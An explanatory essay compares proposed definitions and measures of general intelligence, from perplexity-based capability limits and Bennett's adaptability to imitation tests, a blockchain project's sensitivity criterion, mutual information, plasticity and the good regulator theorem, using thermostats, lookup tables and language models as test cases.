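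In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and Greg Brockman say they want labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Altman and Brockman describe perplexity as their "closest approximation of model IQ", but do not say where the first limit should be. A limit relative to people would also need a human score as a baseline, which OpenAI's figures don't include. In September, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) had described the intelligence of these models as "not directly comparable to human intelligence".

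Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argues that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable and could push labs toward more reinforcement learning. He bases the first objection partly on OpenAI's own models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures below. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

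| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different abilities, because o1 and o3 had much more reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models show a smaller version of this pattern, with near-identical losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss guarantees a minimum level of capability but doesn't limit how capable a model can be.

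Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* supports the same conclusion with an estimate for open-weight models (ones that anyone can download). It finds that among reasoning models whose base models have the same perplexity, capability still rises about half as fast as it does at the open-weight frontier (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure that this would hold for the leading labs' closed models. If it does, perplexity tracks roughly half of the progress measured by the index. Mowshowitz similarly infers from OpenAI's graph that most of the company's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 must have come after pretraining, because the two models, almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss. Pretraining then began to improve again, with a large drop in loss from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2.

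Comparing labs is harder still, because perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If two models each need 24 bits to encode the same sentence, one that divides it into 8 tokens uses 3 bits per token and has a perplexity of 8, while one that divides it into 12 uses 2 bits per token and has a perplexity of 4, although it predicted the sentence no better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which would make them look better if perplexities were compared directly. Dividing the total bits by characters instead of tokens removes this distortion. Labs would also have to agree on the test text. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) object that a single perplexity score usually covers a mixture of different kinds of language, and their benchmark, *Paloma*, measures 546 of them separately.

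Gaming is a worse problem when a measure is used to set a limit than when it is used for research. A lab trying to stay within the limit would need to make its model look worse. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks it could do so with only trivial harm to the abilities that matter. For example, it could flatten the model's probabilities slightly without changing which token is most likely. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberately sabotaging performance on a given dataset would be easy, but thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game than pretraining perplexity.

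Perplexity would give odd results as a criterion for AGI. Thermostats and chess engines have no perplexity, because they don't assign probabilities to text. A giant lookup table that copied a language model would score as well as the model. Even a small table could score a perfect 1 if it contained the test text, which is why labs keep that text out of training. Perplexity also doesn't penalize a language model with fixed weights for forgetting everything between conversations. People have general intelligence, but an adult who got a score by betting on each next token would probably do worse than a current model, because few people can put accurate odds on thousands of possible tokens.

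### Adaptation and the artificial scientist

Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, defines intelligence as adaptation and compares systems by the tasks they complete, whereas a predictor doesn't have to act on its predictions. If system A completes a superset of the tasks that system B completes, A is more adaptable. A task includes a goal and the body and surroundings in which a system pursues it. Bennett intends the definition to cover how much data and energy a system needs, so learning to sort parcels from ten examples could be a different task from learning to do so from ten thousand.

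This definition can rank some pairs of systems but not others. Suppose one robot can boil an egg, read a map and mend a fence, while another can only boil an egg and read a map. The first is more adaptable. If the second robot learns to play the violin, neither robot's tasks include all of the other's, so neither is more adaptable. Even if the first robot learned a thousand more tasks, it wouldn't rank higher unless it could also play the violin.

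Bennett counts a system as an AGI if it adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such an artificial scientist would have to prioritize, plan and perform useful experiments, learn cause and effect, and balance gathering knowledge against using it. This definition sets a threshold, which universal intelligence and perplexity lack. But if "at least as generally" means being able to do everything the scientist can, a machine that outperformed scientists at everything except, say, handling live mice would fail. The threshold also depends on which scientist one chooses, since a chemist and an archaeologist can each do things the other can't.

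Nobody can test a system on every task, so successes alone can't prove that it meets the definition. The practical approach is to look for counterexamples. A tester could give a machine and a group of scientists the same unfamiliar problems, with equal data and time. At least on the strict reading, the machine would fall short if the scientists solved even one problem that it didn't.

Bennett also has a theory of adaptability, which challenges the link between compression and intelligence that underlies both perplexity and AIXI, the ideal agent of the Legg-Hutter theory. *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (Bennett, 2022) starts from Leike and Hutter's finding that AIXI's performance depends on the choice of reference machine. Let $f_1$ be a program that serves as the agent's mind, $f_2$ the machine that interprets it, and $f_3$ the environment that determines whether it succeeds.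 Success depends on the combined result, $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, so a claim about $f_1$ alone means little. Bennett therefore treats mind, body and environment as a single system.

Bennett proposes weakness, or how much a rule leaves open, as an alternative to simplicity. The extension $E_l$ of a rule $l$ is the set of all more complete descriptions compatible with it. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) defines $l_2$ as weaker than $l_1$ if $|E_{l_1}| < |E_{l_2}|$, and as simpler if it has fewer parts. Suppose a learner has seen how drivers respond to red and green lights. "Go unless the light is red" is short and fits everything the learner has seen, but it also means going at amber, for which the learner has no evidence. "Stop at red and go at green" is longer but leaves amber open. A learner that prefers simplicity would choose the first rule, while one that prefers weakness would choose the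 second.

Bennett proves that, within this framework, choosing the weakest rule that fits the examples is necessary and sufficient for the best performance, while choosing the shortest is neither. In experiments with binary arithmetic, a small and artificial problem, the weakest rules generalized correctly 110% to 500% more often than the shortest ones. The proof of optimality in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* assumes that every task is equally likely, which is itself a choice of weights that Legg and Hutter deliberately avoided. The size of an extension also depends on what the system's vocabulary can express. Bennett answers that a physical body fixes the vocabulary, but accepts that every choice of body biases a system in some way.

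Bennett argues that simplicity often works in practice because a system with a finite vocabulary that has to make accurate predictions will tend to use its simplest expressions for its weakest rules. If so, compression can accompany intelligence without causing it. Bennett wrote in 2025 that large models trained on huge datasets, like GPT-4, would always struggle with novelty because novel things are by definition rare in the data. OpenAI's newer models have since solved open mathematical problems (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*), which weakens Bennett's prediction if that prediction applies to language models in general. Bennett could reply that models such as o3, which reason step by step, are hybrids of approximation and more structured problem-solving.

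None of the machines among the reference cases clearly qualifies as an artificial scientist. A thermostat and a chess engine complete far too few tasks, although neither ranks strictly below a human, because the thermostat can keep a room at 20 °C all winter on almost no power and the engine plays better chess. The giant lookup table fails because Bennett's definition, unlike universal intelligence, includes the hardware and its energy use, and the table would not fit in the universe. A language model with fixed weights can plan an experiment and interpret the results, but it may be unable to complete a research project that takes months if it can't retain what it learned. A human scientist qualifies by definition. Other adults qualify only if the criterion counts what they could learn as well as what they can do now.

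### Producing more examples of a concept

Ng sets a much lower bar. A system is intelligent with respect to a concept if, given examples of that concept, it can generate more of them. To make this precise, let $S$ be the given examples and $\hat S$ the system's output. A family $F$ of distinguishers, which can be people or programs, gives each item a score between 0 and 1, and a rule $\sigma$ combines the scores, for instance by averaging them. The system has $\varepsilon$-concept intelligence if

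$$\sup_{f \in F} \left| \sigma\big(\{f(x) : x \in S\}\big) - \sigma\big(\{f(x') : x' \in \hat S\}\big) \right| \le \varepsilon.$$

In words, no distinguisher's average scores for the two sets may differ by more than $\varepsilon$. One of Ng's examples is ChatGPT imitating the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Suppose one judge gives real frames an average of 0.90 for authenticity and ChatGPT's frames 0.84, while a sharper judge gives them 0.88 and 0.70. The larger gap is 0.18, so ChatGPT passes if $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and fails if it is 0.1.

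The result depends heavily on the choice of distinguishers. A photocopier that returns the examples unchanged gets a gap of exactly zero with any distinguishers. If a distinguisher gives 1 to the original examples and 0 to everything else, only copies pass. Ng wants to allow more inventive answers. Given a horse as an example of something that transports people, a system could respond with a car. That works only if the distinguishers judge whether something can carry passengers and ignore whether it has legs. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which differences matter, and for an abstract concept this decision takes most of the effort. Ng also notes that distinguishers can't verify how good a system is if its errors are too small for them to detect.

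The definition applies to each concept separately. Ng cites an experiment in which pigeons learned within 15 to 30 days to classify slides of breast tissue with up to 95% accuracy. By this definition, the pigeons are intelligent with respect to that concept. More general intelligence means covering more concepts, either at once or by adapting as the relevant concepts change. Ng doesn't say how many would be enough for AGI.

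Nearly everything is intelligent at something under this definition. A thermostat qualifies for the concept of correct responses to room temperature, and a chess engine for strong chess moves. Ng explicitly accepts systems that rely on memorization, so the giant lookup table qualifies for every concept that the system it copies does. A language model with fixed weights and no randomness also qualifies, since Ng doesn't require intelligent systems to learn. People qualify for a very wide range of concepts, but not for all of those that machines can handle. The definition lets us compare systems' skill at one concept at a time, but a criterion for AGI would also need to specify a list of concepts and how wide a range of them a system must cover.

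### Passing for another system

In *What is Intelligence?*, a post on the website of MIT's Poggio Lab, Mitropolsky (2026) has AI systems judge each other, whereas Ng's distinguishers are separate from the systems they judge. The idea extends the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human. To compare two systems, A and B, an experimenter tells a copy of B that it will talk either to another copy of B or to A, with equal odds. The experimenter instructs A to imitate B. After the conversation, B guesses which one it was talking to. Mitropolsky writes $A \ge_\varepsilon B$ if B guesses correctly with probability at most $\tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$. A is strictly more intelligent than B if A can pass for B but B can't pass for A.

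The reasoning is that if B can't tell A from itself, then A can do everything B can do, at least as far as B can check. Mitropolsky sees an advantage over ordinary benchmarks, which lose their value when their questions and answers end up in training data. Models that learn about this test in training may get better at asking revealing questions and at imitating each other, which would make the test harder to pass.

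For the comparisons to form a ranking, they have to be transitive, meaning that if A can pass for B and B can pass for C, then A can pass for C. Mitropolsky proves this only for a modified experiment and a special class of systems. The judge can consult a fresh copy of itself, and judges sometimes ask their partner to imitate a third system. The earlier conversation doesn't affect how a system responds to such a request. Suppose B asks A, which is pretending to be B, to imitate C. A's imitation must look to B just like B's own imitation of C, or B would catch it. If C could tell the two imitations apart, B could ask a copy of itself to play C, show it both transcripts, and catch A that way. C therefore can't tell A's imitation from B's, and since it can't tell B's from C itself, A passes for C. Mitropolsky acknowledges that the proof is informal about the size of $\varepsilon$ and about whether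 a judge that could ask the right question actually would.

Mitropolsky also says that any two systems are comparable, so that transitivity would sort them all into levels. But comparability doesn't follow from the definition. If one system speaks Basque but can't multiply large numbers, and another can multiply them but doesn't speak Basque, each can expose the other with a single question, so neither can pass for the other. The ordering is then partial, like Bennett's.

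B may also detect a more capable imitator, A, because A lacks some irrelevant habit of B's. If every copy of B names the same "random" ten-digit number, B can identify A by asking for one. Mitropolsky suggests letting the imitator study B beforehand, which would help. The test can also rank A too high if B is a poor judge. A thermostat can't interrogate anyone, so its guesses would be right about half the time and every system would rank at least as high as it does. That seems right for a thermostat, but a chess engine that can't make an informed guess would also rank no higher than a person, even though no person could imitate its play.

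A giant lookup table ranks equal to the system it copies. Comparing a language model with people is harder, because two people are not copies of each other as two instances of a model are. If the judge's alternative partner is some other person, the experiment becomes a version of the Turing test, and a model that passes ranks at least as high as people. People would find it much harder to pass for the model, since they can't match its speed or range of knowledge, so the model could easily rank strictly higher even if it couldn't learn anything lasting.

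In March 2026 Mitropolsky was preparing to test leading models against one another, but acknowledged that they might all guess correctly only about half the time. The ordering would then rank them equally, no matter how much their scores on other tests differed.

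## Sensitivity of a model to differences in the world

The formal measures so far judge a system by what comes out of it, such as the reward it earns or the tokens it predicts. One proposal looks instead at how a system's model depends on the world. A model $m$ is AGI, on this proposal, if and only if

$$\left\| \frac{\partial m}{\partial w} \right\| \gg 0,$$

where $w$ is the world itself and not a model of it. In words, a model is AGI if it would be very different had the world been different. This is the sensitivity criterion.

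The criterion comes from an unsigned, undated web note a few lines long. It appears on two websites of BABEL, a blockchain project that wants the public to build and own an open-source AGI. BABEL's *Blockchain AGI Bridged Ecosystem Layer1* lists the definition under "The Science". Nobody seems to have published a discussion of it, and BABEL itself measures progress differently. *Quantification Method of PoWoC*, a page on the project's payment scheme, treats an AGI's compression rate, the share of storage space it saves, as its IQ. The scheme pays contributors for raising that rate. The idea in the note still deserves a careful look, because it is hard to see how a machine could understand the world if its model would have been the same whatever the world was like.

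### A different world, not a later moment

A partial derivative measures how fast a quantity changes as one of the things it depends on changes and the rest stay fixed. For example, if a taxi fare depends on distance and waiting time, and each kilometer adds $2, the partial derivative of the fare with respect to distance is $2 per kilometer, however long the taxi waits. A model likewise depends on both the world and the time. The note holds the time fixed, so it compares this world with a parallel universe at the same moment, not with this world tomorrow.

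The criterion counts how a model would have differed if the world had been different, not how much the model changes over time. A printed map of London has this kind of dependence even though it never changes, because it would have been different if the Thames had taken another course. The criterion does not count the changes a clock makes every second, since the clock would run the same way in almost any world.

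Unlike the sensitivity criterion, many definitions of intelligence require adaptation, which takes time. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes one by the AI researcher Pei Wang, in which an intelligent system adapts to its environment despite insufficient knowledge and resources. A system that has stopped learning no longer adapts, but it could still meet the sensitivity criterion.

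The note adds a limit:

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} m \cong w.$$

The symbol $\cong$ usually means that two structures match part for part. The note assumes that AGI technology keeps improving with time, so the limit means that models will eventually correspond to the world. No machine could literally match the whole world this way, since a machine smaller than the world has too few parts. The limit also requires nothing of any particular model, since a series of models could be wrong about everything until 2100 and still approach the limit afterward.

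The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a similar dependence much earlier in *True Believers*, an essay about what it takes to have beliefs. An ordinary thermostat has such limited connections to the world that the same mechanism could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can recognize shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of environments in which the device would work without some internal change. If someone moves it to a different environment, it responds by changing its internal state to suit the new surroundings.

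Dennett's account differs from the note's in two important ways. First, Dennett requires the device to respond appropriately, so a large change in its state isn't enough. Second, he sees a long series of increasingly demanding representations, with human beings far along it, and no "magic moment" at which a thermostat becomes a system that represents the world.

### Missing distances and a missing unit

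The ordinary definition of a derivative is

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial w} = \lim_{h \to 0} \frac{m(w+h) - m(w)}{h}.$$

To use it, one must be able to add a small difference $h$ to a world and subtract one model from another. This requires a space of possible worlds, a space of possible models and a distance on each, none of which the note provides.

Defining distances between worlds is the harder problem. For example, Mount Everest could stand a meter further east, gravity could be 1% stronger, or Nixon could have won the 1960 US presidential election. The note provides no way to determine which of these differences is largest.

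A distance between models is easier to define, but the obvious choice for neural networks, comparing their weights, works badly. If someone reorders a network's internal units and moves their connections with them, the list of weights changes but every answer stays the same. The distance between the old and new weights can then be large even though the model represents exactly what it did before. Comparing answers avoids this problem, but someone has to choose the questions.

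Many machines also change in jumps. Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on below 20 °C. At 15 °C or 25 °C, a slightly warmer room doesn't change its state, so the derivative is zero. At exactly 20 °C the state jumps, so the derivative doesn't exist. The same is true of any deterministic program on a digital computer, because it has a finite number of states and can't change smoothly between them. Read literally, the formula would exclude all such programs, however intelligent.

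Even with all the distances defined, "much greater than zero" has no clear meaning. If a thermometer's maker relabels its scale so that 20 becomes 200 and 21 becomes 210, the display goes up by 10 instead of 1 when the room warms by one degree. Similarly, multiplying a model's coordinates by ten multiplies the norm by ten without adding any information to the model. The symbol $\gg$ has a clear meaning when it compares two quantities of the same kind. For example, the Sun's mass is much greater than the Earth's in both kilograms and pounds. Zero provides no scale for comparison, so the criterion needs a unit.

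The norm also condenses sensitivity to many features of the world into one number, so a narrow system can score higher than a broad one. This is a serious fault in a criterion for *general* intelligence. Suppose system A responds to one feature at a rate of 100 and ignores 99 others, while system B responds to all 100 features at a rate of 5 each, with a separate part of its model for each feature. A scores higher under two common norms. One takes the largest response, which gives 100 for A and 5 for B. The other takes the square root of the sum of squares, which gives 100 for A and 50 for B.

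### Four possible worlds

Information theory offers a way around the problem of units. The mutual information between the world $W$ and a model $M$ is the amount by which knowing the model's state reduces uncertainty about the world:

$$I(W;M) = H(W) - H(W \mid M).$$

Here $H(W)$ is the uncertainty about the world before one knows the state of the model, and $H(W \mid M)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. Both are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip.

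Suppose only four worlds are possible, all equally likely, in which the weather is warm or cold and dry or wet. The uncertainty is 2 bits, one for whether it is warm and one for whether it is dry. Four systems respond to these worlds as follows.

| System | Warm, dry | Warm, wet | Cold, dry | Cold, wet | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate model | warm, dry | warm, wet | cold, dry | cold, wet | 2 bits |
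| Scrambler | warm, wet | cold, dry | cold, wet | warm, dry | 2 bits |
| Thermostat | off | off | on | on | 1 bit |
| Constant | warm, dry | warm, dry | warm, dry | warm, dry | 0 bits |

The accurate model's state leaves no uncertainty about the world, so its mutual information is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. The thermostat's state leaves two worlds possible, so it has 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The constant leaves all four possible, so it has 2 − 2 = 0 bits. Multiplying all the labels by ten or translating them into Greek doesn't change these values.

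The scrambler also has 2 bits, since each world puts it in a different state, but it is wrong in every world, while the constant is right in one. Any measure based only on how many worlds a model distinguishes will rank the scrambler equal to the accurate model. A distance between states wouldn't help either, because the scrambler uses the same four states in a different order, and one can choose the distances so that all four are equally far apart. The two models differ in correspondence, meaning that only the accurate model's states match the worlds that produce them. The note mentions correspondence only as the limit that technology will approach. Its condition for being AGI doesn't include correspondence, so the scrambler meets that condition whenever the accurate model does.

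The scrambler could be seen as using a code, since someone who knew the code could tell the weather perfectly from its state. Whether the scrambler is wrong therefore depends on what its states mean. According to Dennett, an internal state represents something only through its role in regulating behavior. Suppose the scrambler controls a robot that packs a bag, and its state on a cold, dry day is "cold, wet". If this state makes the robot pack an umbrella, the model is wrong. If the robot packs a coat and no umbrella, then "cold, wet" means cold, dry weather, and the model is accurate.

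Mutual information also requires a probability for each world. If cold weather has a probability of 1%, the thermostat's information falls from 1 bit to about 0.08, although the thermostat hasn't changed. Someone has to choose these probabilities, as with the reference machine for universal intelligence.

### Information that reaches actions

The closest published relative of the sensitivity criterion is a measure of how far an agent's observations influence its actions. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, call this influence plasticity. Leaving out the time intervals, they define the plasticity of an agent $\pi$ relative to a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$ as

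$$\mathfrak{P}(\pi, \mathcal{E}) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} I(O \to A).$$

The quantity $I(O \to A)$ is the directed information from observations to actions. It sums, over all steps, how much the observations so far reveal about the next action beyond what earlier actions already reveal. It is intended to capture how much the agent's actions would have differed if the environment had unfolded differently, which is close to the note's question. It is measured in bits, so it doesn't need a separate unit.

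An agent that always does the same thing has zero plasticity, as expected. More surprisingly, every agent in a deterministic environment, where its actions determine what it will observe, also has zero plasticity. A mouse that learns its way around a maze with fixed walls scores zero. It still scores zero relative to a set of ten such mazes, because the definition takes the highest score in any one of them. To compare worlds as in the note, one would have to treat "a maze drawn at random from these ten" as a single environment.

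Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent can't maximize both sensitivity and empowerment over the same stretch of time. Empowerment is influence in the other direction, from an agent's actions to what it later observes. They illustrate the tradeoff with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the light switches at random and the lever does nothing, so the mouse has the most to learn and no control. In the rightmost room, the mouse fully controls the light with the lever and learns nothing new from it. If the same holds for AGI, more sensitivity isn't always better, because an agent that gets things done makes part of its world predictable.

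They speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. This is a test for agency and a very low bar for intelligence, since a thermostat in a drafty house would pass it. They also describe a version that replaces actions with the agent's memory or other internal states, which is closer to the note's $m$. A later paper, *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026), studies one agent in one specific environment.

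Plasticity doesn't separate good responses from bad ones, and neither does the number of bits one learns about an environment by learning which policy is best in it. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) derives this number for environments with $n$ states and $k$ possible actions in each, assuming no initial knowledge of where each action leads. There are $k^n$ ways to assign an action to each state. By symmetry, each assignment is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, so learning which is optimal provides exactly $n \log_2 k$ bits. For example, with ten rooms and four possible moves in each, that is 20 bits.

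The result holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state. It therefore also holds for an agent that seeks the *lowest* possible reward, since minimizing a reward is the same as maximizing its opposite. Such an agent is the scrambler again, this time in its actions: it carries just as much information about its surroundings and does as badly as possible. (*General agents contain world models* (2025) reaches a stronger conclusion about agents that can achieve many different goals.)

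### Cameras and built-in knowledge

The scrambler is an artificial example, but ordinary cameras also meet the sensitivity criterion easily. A photograph of a street would have been different if almost anything visible in the street had been different. With 12 million pixels and 24 bits per pixel, it can hold up to 288 million bits, far more than a person would remember after a glance. The photograph is also accurate, so adding correspondence to the criterion would exclude the scrambler but not the camera. Sound recorders and seismographs would also meet the expanded criterion.

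Every lossless file compressor would also be fully sensitive to differences between files, because it must turn different files into different compressed files to be able to restore them. A bad compressor preserves as many differences as a good one. BABEL's two standards therefore measure different things, since the compression rate can distinguish these programs and sensitivity can't.

The objection that a recording isn't a model depends largely on how "model" is defined, and the note doesn't define it. Researchers don't agree on a definition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" surprisingly ambiguous and observes that even a policy can be seen as containing a model implicitly.

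The camera falls short because it can't use the information it records. A photograph full of open umbrellas contains good evidence of rain, but the camera can't infer that the grass in the next street is wet, or decide to stay indoors. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) cites an argument by Giovanni Pezzulo, Thomas Parr and Karl Friston that intelligent behavior depends on internal models that guide action, which the camera lacks. The three researchers also argue that passive generative AI lacks the closed loop between perceiving and acting that real understanding requires, so whether a language model meets this standard might depend on whether its harness lets it act.

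The criterion may also exclude too much, because some knowledge, such as the fact that seventeen is prime, shouldn't vary with the world. A program that derives theorems from built-in axioms would derive the same ones in every possible world, so its sensitivity would be zero however good its proofs were. A defender could reasonably answer that an AGI must also know about the world, but the criterion would still give no credit for the ability to prove theorems, which most people would count as a major part of intelligence.

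If a system has built-in knowledge of contingent facts, whether it is sensitive depends on when the two worlds begin to differ, and the note doesn't specify this. A spider can spin a web without learning how. It would spin the same kind of web if the insects around it were different this year, but if they had been different for millions of years, natural selection would probably have produced a spider with different instincts. Similarly, a robot that comes with a map of one factory has the same map wherever someone puts it, but its designers would have given it a different map if the factory had been different when they drew it.

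### Language models with fixed weights

Whether a language model passes depends on when the worlds start to differ. It passes if they start to differ before its training. Suppose Australia had kept its parliament in Melbourne instead of moving it to Canberra in 1927. Many web pages would call Melbourne the capital, so developers would have trained the model on different text and ended up with different weights.

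Now suppose Australia moves its capital back to Melbourne after the model's training. The weights stay the same, and without news of the move the model will keep answering "Canberra". If a user shows it a news report, it can answer "Melbourne", but only for the rest of that conversation. So if the worlds differ only after training, the weights fail the sensitivity test, but the model's temporary state passes as long as the evidence remains available.

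The note's reference to parallel universes fits the more generous reading, in which the worlds may always have been different, and so does the rest of the project. BABEL describes AGI as compressing the data of the whole internet, and its page *Foundation Model* compares an already trained model to the standard library of a programming language and AGI to the language itself. These descriptions would be odd if models with fixed weights could never qualify.

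But a printed encyclopedia also meets the criterion on the generous reading, since it would have named Melbourne too. This reading mostly tests the process that produced the model. An encyclopedia depends on the world because its editors investigated it, and weights depend on the world because a training procedure extracted patterns from what people wrote. A difference that begins after training tests the finished system instead. *what environment properties select agents for world modeling*, a LessWrong forum post, describes a spectrum from systems whose behavior is fixed before use, like lookup tables, to ideal agents that continually adapt to their circumstances. Language models that learn from examples in a conversation fall between lookup tables and human beings. If the difference begins late enough, the sensitivity criterion would rank systems in roughly this order.

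### A workable version

The most defensible repair is to replace the derivative with a comparison of a limited number of environments that an experimenter can build. The experimenter chooses a feature, such as which of two identical-looking doors in a warehouse leads to the loading bay, and builds two environments, $w$ and $w'$, that differ only in that feature. One copy of the system explores $w$ and another explores $w'$ for the same length of time, which produces two policies, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_{w'}$.

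The experimenter first checks accuracy, by asking each copy which door is right or by examining its internal states. Then each copy makes one delivery in both environments. Using $V$ for expected reward as before, the benefit of having learned in the right world is

$$G = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(V^{\pi_w}_{w} + V^{\pi_{w'}}_{w'}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(V^{\pi_{w'}}_{w} + V^{\pi_w}_{w'}\right).$$

This is the average reward in the environment that a copy explored, minus the average reward in the environment it didn't explore. Suppose a delivery earns 0.9 if the robot picks the right door immediately and 0.3 if it has to turn back.

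| System | Average in its own environment | Average after the swap | $G$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot that learned which door is right | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Robot with a scrambled memory | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Robot with a built-in map of $w$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Camera | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scrambled robot's memory is just as sensitive as the first robot's, but its score is now negative. The camera scores zero because it can't deliver anything, and multiplying a robot's internal coordinates by ten doesn't change its score. The robot with the built-in map gets no credit for being right in one of the worlds, since it would have had the same map in either. That is fair in a test of sensitivity, as long as nobody takes a zero to mean the robot lacks useful knowledge.

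The doors have to look identical for a similar reason. If the loading bay were visible through one of them, a good robot would succeed in both environments without having learned anything beforehand, so $G$ would be zero whether or not the robot could learn. The test therefore measures only what a system learns and remembers.

It also needs many features, since one pair of doors is little evidence of general intelligence, but the list doesn't have to include everything. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* says that a model need not capture every aspect of its environment, and that what it should represent depends on what is useful for prediction and decisions. What is useful depends on the agent and the decisions it has to make, so a list made up mostly of warehouse features would favor warehouse robots. Whoever writes the list therefore decides what "general" means, as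 with Goertzel's weights for environments and goals.

An ordinary thermostat scores zero throughout, because it reacts to the current temperature and stores nothing. A chess engine that doesn't learn from its games also scores zero. The giant lookup table again scores as well as the system it copies, because $G$ depends only on behavior. A language model with fixed weights can score well if the record of its exploration stays in the conversation or in the harness's notes, but it would score zero if the delivery began a new conversation with no notes.

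A person would do well on most features that people can perceive, and badly on others. Dennett discusses Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except for some property that we can't detect, such as the chemical makeup of what its inhabitants call water. Someone moved there overnight would never notice the difference, but a machine with a built-in spectrometer would. An experimenter who uses a human score as the threshold for AGI would have to decide whether people may use instruments.

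Without such a threshold, $G$ is only a measure. It resembles existing controlled tests such as ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system in unfamiliar games and scores how well it works them out. Those tests usually don't include the swap, which shows whether a system succeeded because of what it had learned about that particular world or would have behaved the same way in another.

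## Whether general competence requires a model of the world

Universal intelligence measures a system's results, while the sensitivity criterion tests the model inside it. The two approaches would mostly agree if no system could succeed at many different tasks without an accurate model of the world. *General agents contain world models* contrasts this idea with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model. On that view, a machine can behave intelligently by continually observing its surroundings and reacting to them, without representing them. Several theorems now support the claim that broad competence requires a model, although they use "model" in a rather weak sense.

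### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. Taken literally, the title means that any machine that controls its surroundings well is a model of them.

Conant and Ashby's theorem concerns the best regulators, meaning those that make the outcome as predictable as possible. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) point out that the theorem establishes only that one of these regulators always responds to the same state of the system in the same way. Conant and Ashby interpreted such a fixed rule as a model, but a rule that takes the same action in every state also qualifies, and following it requires no information about the system.

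### Systems that would have acted differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is very good at stopping the water, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximize profit does meet the definition, since it would choose other prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

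They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can run left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Running right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. A clockwork mouse that always runs right would do equally well. To tell them apart, an experimenter can make the cheese appear on the left with probability 0.9 instead, and give both mice enough trials to learn of the change. The real mouse switches to running left and still succeeds 70% of the time, while the clockwork mouse drops to 30%.

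This test is similar to the sensitivity criterion, but it compares policies instead of models and covers only changes that affect what the system's actions achieve. For the mouse, that excludes a change such as moving Mount Everest.

As with the sensitivity criterion, whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether the process that created it is included. Kenton and colleagues don't count a thermostat as an agent, because if someone replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in the cold. They do count the thermostat together with its design process, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Likewise, a policy that stops learning after training counts only together with its training process. By this reasoning, an ordinary chess engine isn't an agent on its own either, because it would keep playing for checkmate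 even if losing earned the reward.

People clearly meet this criterion, partly because it is easy to tell them that their actions now have different consequences. You can also tell a language model with fixed weights, at least within one conversation, so it can meet the criterion for many changes that someone describes to it.

The definition is a test for agency that a mouse passes. A criterion for general intelligence would have to require adaptation to many kinds of change.

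### Adapting to many changes

Richens and Everitt proved that a system needs a causal model to adapt to enough changes in its environment. Such a model consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and the probability of each effect given its causes. Their proof covers a system that makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, and an observer who knows the system's goal. The environment can change through interventions, which set a variable to some value or transform it regardless of the other variables.

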